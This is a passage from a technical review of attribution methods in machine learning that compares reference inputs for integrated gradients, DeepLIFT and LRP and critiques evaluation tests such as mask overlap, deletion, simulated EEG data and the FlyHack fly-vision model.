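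The improvement comes from a few changes to the backward pass. The method treats the scaling factor in each normalisation layer as a constant and uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope at each activation function. That ratio is the Rescale multiplier for a reference of zero. Relevance patching therefore mixes two references. The second prompt determines the differences, but the coefficients come from the original prompt and an implicit comparison with zero.

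As a result, the estimates aren't complete, and saturation can still make them wrong. For the function in the example above, LRP-0 has coefficients of 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Replacing $a = 2$ with 0 lowers the output by 1, but the estimate is 0. The difference rule would estimate this change correctly because its multipliers depend on both inputs.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared their method with IG in a search for the internal features that make Pythia-70M match verbs to their subjects. The feature sets the two methods found preserved the model's behaviour about equally well, although IG needed ten steps along its path. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues name free-form text and cases without a known counterfactual prompt as open problems.

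*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) applies IG, instead of relevance patching, to longer text. The researchers gave two language models descriptions of ethical conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a search of 500 of its responses found only 113 that explicitly acknowledged it.

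Adding a sentence to a prompt shifts all the later words, so one can't subtract activations position by position. Im and colleagues instead hold the response fixed and train a small module to edit the model's activations until its next-word predictions resemble those under the other prompt. Integrated gradients (IG) then divides the improvement among the edits, using the unedited activations as the reference. Within each response, they compared ten of these scores with the effects of removing the edits. The median rank correlations were 0.58 and 0.68 for the two models, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 for edit size alone. Many of the highest scores fell on the question itself and on spaces, line breaks and punctuation.

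### Tests with generated images

Eckstein and colleagues' experiment with DeepLIFT is the closest test of the difference rule with generated counterfactuals. They replaced DeepLIFT's ordinary reference with the counterfactual and compared DAC scores, which are based on swapping regions between the two images. The score rose from 0.43 to 0.79 on the synapse images, from 0.79 to 0.84 on handwritten digits, and from 0.70 to 0.90 and 0.51 to 0.91 on the two artificial datasets.

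The synapse results also suggest that DeepLIFT's multipliers matter. With the same counterfactuals, multiplying the difference between the images by the slope at the counterfactual scored only 0.65. This simpler method scored within 0.02 of DeepLIFT on the other three datasets, but there the plain difference between the images already did as well as DeepLIFT.

These experiments don't cover LRP's epsilon, gamma or z-plus rules, and neither do Shih and colleagues' tests of GANMEX or Geiger and colleagues' tests on medical images. The case for using a generated counterfactual in LRP therefore rests on the derivation and on results for DeepLIFT.

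There is some evidence that DeepLIFT is a good substitute. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2023) compared attribution methods on networks that infer from brain scans what a person is doing or feeling. Both LRP and the methods with an explicit reference identified the activity the networks relied on better than gradient maps did. Thomas and colleagues recommend DeepLIFT, its Shapley-based variant and IG for understanding a network's decisions. These three methods also did well in tests of whether the maps depend on the model and the data. The study compared methods with each other and did not measure what a counterfactual would add to any of them.

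## How to tell whether one reference is better than another

Completeness holds for every reference, so it can't be used to rank them. The rankings in earlier sections come from other tests and often disagree. For example, IG² was best at picking out objects in photographs but did worse than an all-zeros reference on medical images. The rankings disagree partly because the tests measure different things.

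### Overlap with expert masks

An expert mask marks where a person sees the disease or the object. An attribution map that stays inside the mask agrees with the expert, but it describes the model correctly only if the model relies on the same evidence. Users often want to find out whether it does.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example of an attribution map that looks right but is wrong. Sturmfels and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner encoded the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, while an edge detector, which doesn't use the network, traced the outline of the digit. Scoring the maps by how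 well they match a mask drawn around the digit would favour the edge detector.

So an accurate map of a model that relies on a spurious cue should fail the mask test, and a reference can pass the test by hiding the cue. In the earlier example of a tumour and a hospital's marker, the reference that keeps the marker puts all the credit inside the tumour mask. With a reference that lacks both, the tumour and the marker each get a credit of 1, so half the attribution is outside the mask. The first reference scores better on the test, although only the second shows that the model relies on the marker.

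Which method looks best can also depend on how the overlap is scored. Besides the two scores reported earlier, Geiger and colleagues computed the mean squared error between each map and the mask, after capping the map at its 99.9th percentile so that a few extreme pixels wouldn't dominate. For manometry, the raw difference from the VAE's healthy version had the best ranking score but the worst squared error, 0.059, compared with 0.042 for IG with the same reference.

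### Deletion tests

A deletion test, such as pixel-flipping, queries the model itself, so it can give a high score to a map that highlights a spurious cue the model uses. But the values that replace the deleted pixels are themselves a reference input.

In a linear model with slopes $w_i$, replacing $x_i$ by $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is the IG attribution with $r$ as the reference. The map computed from $r$ therefore puts the pixels in the best possible order for a deletion test that replaces them with $r$.

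The three-pixel detector $f = p_1 - p_2 + p_3$ shows the effect. Its output for the input (1, 0, 1) is 2. The table gives the output after deleting the pixel that each map ranks highest, where lower is better.

| Map | Deleted pixel becomes black | Deleted pixel becomes white |
|---|---|---|
| IG from black | 1 | 2 |
| IG from white | 2 | 1 |

Each reference scores best on the test that replaces deleted pixels with its own colour. This holds only approximately in a real network, but the blurred reference did well when Sturmfels and colleagues deleted pixels by blurring them, which suggests the same bias. Eckstein and colleagues' swap test could also have this bias, because it fills in pixels from the counterfactual.

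The altered images are also unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because of this difference rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this objection also applies to IG, because it evaluates the model on blends of two images.

One remedy, credited to Hooker and colleagues, is to delete the highest-ranked pixels from the training and test images, train a new model on what remains, and measure how much accuracy falls. The new model is used to images with missing pixels, but it may find the same information elsewhere. Suppose two features are almost copies of each other and the original model uses only the first. A correct map attributes the output entirely to the first feature. When that feature is deleted, the new model can use the second and do nearly as well, which makes the correct map look bad. The retraining test therefore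 measures how much information the deleted pixels add to the rest of the data, which may differ from how much the original model relied on them.

Computing time also complicates comparisons that include averages over many references. Sturmfels and colleagues ran every method with 500 samples, but an average over training images usually needs more samples to converge than a single black image does, so some of the difference between two references may come from sampling error.

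### Geiger and colleagues' check of deletion tests

Geiger and colleagues checked whether deletion tests work on medical images by building a map that should do well on them. They took the IG map from an all-zeros reference and set every attribution outside the expert mask to zero. If deletion tests give better scores to medically relevant maps, deleting pixels in this map's order should quickly lower the classifier's confidence.

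They ran two versions of the test, one deleting the highest-ranked pixels and the other deleting a growing square around the map's centre of mass. They also tried three replacements: the image's average value, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and the average healthy training scan at each pixel. According to the main text, the restricted map did not produce low confidence curves on any of the three datasets. In the appendix, they write more mildly that the map was not consistently among the best, particularly when they deleted the highest-ranked pixels. The results also changed with the replacement, and they had no way to decide which replacement to trust.

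Geiger and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use information outside the mask, or that the strangeness of the altered images may account for most of the drop in confidence. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so they don't use deletion tests to judge references.

If strange images explain the result, the deletion test is misleading. But if the classifier uses tissue outside the mask, the restricted map leaves out real evidence, so the deletion test correctly penalises it and the mask scores are misleading.

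The restricted map may also have been a weak candidate. Because it uses the zero reference, it still misses low pressures in manometry. Every pixel outside the mask scores zero, so the order of deletion is arbitrary once the pixels with nonzero scores have been deleted. A healthy-version map restricted to the mask would have avoided the first problem.

In the appendix, Geiger and colleagues accept that deletion tests may capture which pixels matter to the classifier, but say they are interested in whether those pixels are medically meaningful. That aim is reasonable, and their mask scores are good evidence that healthy references give maps a doctor would recognise. The scores are weaker evidence for the paper's other claim, that such maps are more faithful to the classifier.

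### Simulated data with known answers

Simulated data require neither an expert's mask nor a replacement value, because whoever makes the data knows where the signal is. In the corner-patch example, Sturmfels and colleagues planted a cue and then checked that the network used it.

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) did this on a larger scale in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is hard to know which part of a real recording matters, so they simulated one-second recordings from 62 electrodes by adding a known signal to noise.

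In one of the three tests, the signal was a brief rise or fall in voltage, and a network sorted the recordings into four classes. The classes differed in when the signal came (after about 60, 500 or 900 milliseconds), whether the voltage rose or fell, and where in the brain the signal originated. Each class had 10,000 recordings. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, while the network was right 99.5% of the time at the lowest of five noise levels and 73.7% at the highest.

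Twelve attribution methods were compared by the share of attribution that fell on the signal. DeepLIFT was the most accurate, followed by LRP and gradient times input. The same three were also the most accurate in a second test, in which the classes differed in frequency. In a third test, the network had to tell which side of the brain the signal came from, and GradCAM was more accurate than DeepLIFT as long as the noise was not too strong.

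They also repeated the analysis with random labels and with random weights. The plain gradient had located the frequency signals well, but its maps hardly changed in either case. Like the edge detector, it found a pattern in the data whether or not the network had learned to use it. A good location score therefore doesn't show that a map reflects what the network learned, even when the location is known for certain.

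Randomisation tests can also be misleading. In another of Sturmfels and colleagues' altered digit datasets, the brightness of noise scattered over the whole image encoded the digit. Expected gradients produced maps that looked the same for an accurate network and a random one, even though the accurate network did use the noise.

The EEG study compares methods rather than references, since DeepLIFT used an all-zeros reference throughout. Zero is an unusually good reference here because voltages fluctuate around it, so a flat line is close to a recording with no signal. The same simulation could also test counterfactual references, because each recording is noise plus an added signal. Leaving out the signal would give an exact counterfactual, as the unaltered scans did in the implanted-tumour experiment.

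Knowing where the signal is still doesn't tell us which parts of the input the network uses. A network could recognise an early signal partly by the quiet stretches at 500 and 900 milliseconds, where signals from the other classes would have been. The score would treat any attribution to those stretches as an error. The results also may not transfer to real recordings. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal acknowledge that synthetic EEG only approximates measured EEG and lacks many of its artefacts.

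### Predicting the effect of a change

A more direct test is to change the input and check whether the attributions predicted the model's behavior. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) did this in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* with a model that answers questions about short texts. For one question, whether two astronauts were both from Germany, they swapped the nationalities in the text to make four versions and recorded whether the model's answer ever changed.

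They then tried to predict this from the attributions for the original text alone. If the total attribution on the relevant words exceeded a threshold, they predicted that the answer would change. On 50 yes/no questions, the predictions from IG, LIME and SHAP were each right 72% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. Their own method, which scores pairs of words through the model's attention, reached 84%. They chose each method's threshold to give the best accuracy on the same 50 questions, so these figures are somewhat inflated.

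In one of the failures, the question was about two documentaries. IG gave high scores to both occurrences of the word "documentary", but replacing either or both with "romance" did not change the model's answer of yes.

IG for text usually uses mask or padding tokens as the reference, so its scores are based on comparing the input with a version whose words are missing, but the test replaced words with other words. Ye and colleagues didn't vary the reference, so their results don't show how much of the error came from this mismatch.

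### FlyHack

The mismatch is easier to isolate in a network small enough for researchers to test every part. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) uses flyvis, a model of how fruit flies see motion. The model's wiring follows an anatomical map of the fly's visual system, and its connections between cell types fall into 604 classes, each with one adjustable strength. The attributions score these classes (called connections from here on) instead of input pixels.

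For each connection, Dhawan replaced the current flowing through it and measured how much the model's response fell. There were three kinds of replacement:

- no current at all;
- an average current from a separate set of movies;
- the current that flowed at the same moment when the model watched a different stimulus.

The last is a counterfactual replacement. Dhawan repeated all this for ten trained versions of the model and two behaviours. In the first, the model outputs the direction in which stripes are moving. In the second, the stripes swap light and dark at every step, and the model outputs the direction opposite to their motion.

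The choice of replacement can change which connection ranks as more important. Suppose connection A carries a current of 10 under both stimuli, connection B carries 2 under the first and −2 under the second, and the response rises by 1 for each extra unit of current in either connection. Under the first stimulus, cutting A lowers the response by 10, and cutting B lowers it by 2. Replacing each connection's current with its value under the second stimulus lowers the response by 0 for A and 4 for B, so B now ranks above A.

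Dhawan tested IG and attribution patching, the first-order method described in the previous section, each with zero as the reference and with references matched to the other replacements. Matched IG starts with all 604 currents replaced and gradually restores the original ones. The table shows the rank correlation between the attributions and the measured effects, averaged over the ten models. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

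| Method and reference | Replacement in the test | Moving stripes | Reversed motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 |
| IG, zero | Counterfactual | 0.218 | −0.061 |
| IG, counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.638 | 0.118 |
| First-order, zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 |
| First-order, zero | Counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 |
| First-order, counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 |

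Attributions computed with a zero reference predicted the effects of cutting connections fairly well, but predicted the effects of counterfactual replacement poorly or not at all. Matching the reference to the replacement restored most of the agreement, except for IG on reversed motion. The pattern was similar for average currents, where matching raised the first-order method's correlation on moving stripes from 0.190 to 0.884.

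The low correlation of 0.118 is more likely due to a difference in method than to noise. Matched IG replaces all the currents together, while the test replaces them one at a time, and Dhawan notes that these are not the same. In the earlier product example, setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, but IG from (0, 0) gives each only 1/2. In a recurrent network with hundreds of interacting connections, differences like this could easily change the ranking. Noise is a possible cause because the reversed-motion response was very weak in most of the models, and in six of them it was at most about 2% of the response to moving stripes. But the first-order method reached 0.762 on the same measurements, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason.

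The mismatch mattered much less for finding the most important connections. Of the 20 with the largest counterfactual effects, IG placed about 9 in its own top 20 with the zero reference and about 10 with the matched one. So much of the difference in correlation could come from connections that hardly matter, whose order Dhawan warns against interpreting. But those connections can't explain all of it, at least for average currents. When Dhawan compared only connections that ranked among the top 100 by measured effect, matching still raised the first-order method's correlation from 0.132 to 0.783, averaged over both behaviours.

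Dhawan concludes that the methods mostly didn't fail. The attributions from zero were good answers to the different causal question of what happens when a connection carries no current. An intervention test can therefore rank references only after someone has chosen the intervention. An engineer who wants to remove connections should use zero. A doctor who asks how the diagnosis would change if part of a scan looked healthy has chosen a counterfactual replacement, and can't expect an attribution from black to predict its effect.

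For images, the corresponding test would replace one patch of a scan at a time with the same patch from its healthy version and compare the resulting changes in output with the attributions. FlyHack makes it plausible that a counterfactual reference would do well on this test, but it covers only one architecture, and its counterfactual currents came from a second real stimulus rather than a generator. A generator's mistakes would affect both the attributions and the replacement patches.

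### Circularity

The classifier being explained sometimes helps to make the reference, which can make a good result circular. Geiger and colleagues' VAE search changes a scan in whatever way makes the classifier more confident that it is healthy. IG then uses the same classifier to measure how much those changes matter. The changes are bound to matter to that classifier, even if they are adversarial and have no medical meaning.

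A check of the reference can be circular too. To test whether better counterfactuals give better maps, Geiger and colleagues scored each generated image by its similarity to the five most similar healthy scans and compared this score with the share of attribution outside the mask. Images more similar to healthy scans generally had better maps, except for the diffusion model's X-rays. But they measured similarity with the classifier's own internal features, which reintroduces the bias mentioned earlier. They caution that the score is only an approximation, since nobody knows the true counterfactuals.

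They answer the charge of circularity mainly with the diffusion model, which generates healthy versions without using the classifier, so its changes can exploit the classifier's weaknesses only by chance. The mask scores support this answer, since the diffusion references also beat zeros on all three datasets. The VAE's references scored better than the diffusion model's on manometry, possibly because the classifier guided the VAE, but the VAE may simply have generated better counterfactuals there.

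A generator that doesn't use the classifier isn't fully independent of it, because both learn from images labelled healthy or diseased. If diseased scans in the training data often carry a certain hospital's marker, both may learn to associate the marker with disease. The generator's settings could also link the two. Geiger and colleagues chose different noise levels and guidance strengths for different datasets after several runs. Choosing such settings by how well the resulting maps match the masks would make the evaluation circular again.

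Like the cycle-GANs, a generator that is independent of the classifier may leave unchanged a feature that only the classifier relies on. But its independence allows a useful control: randomising the classifier's weights doesn't change the reference, so any remaining overlap with the mask must come from the generator. Much of the overlap would probably disappear, since the raw differences between the images overlapped with the masks much less than the IG maps did.
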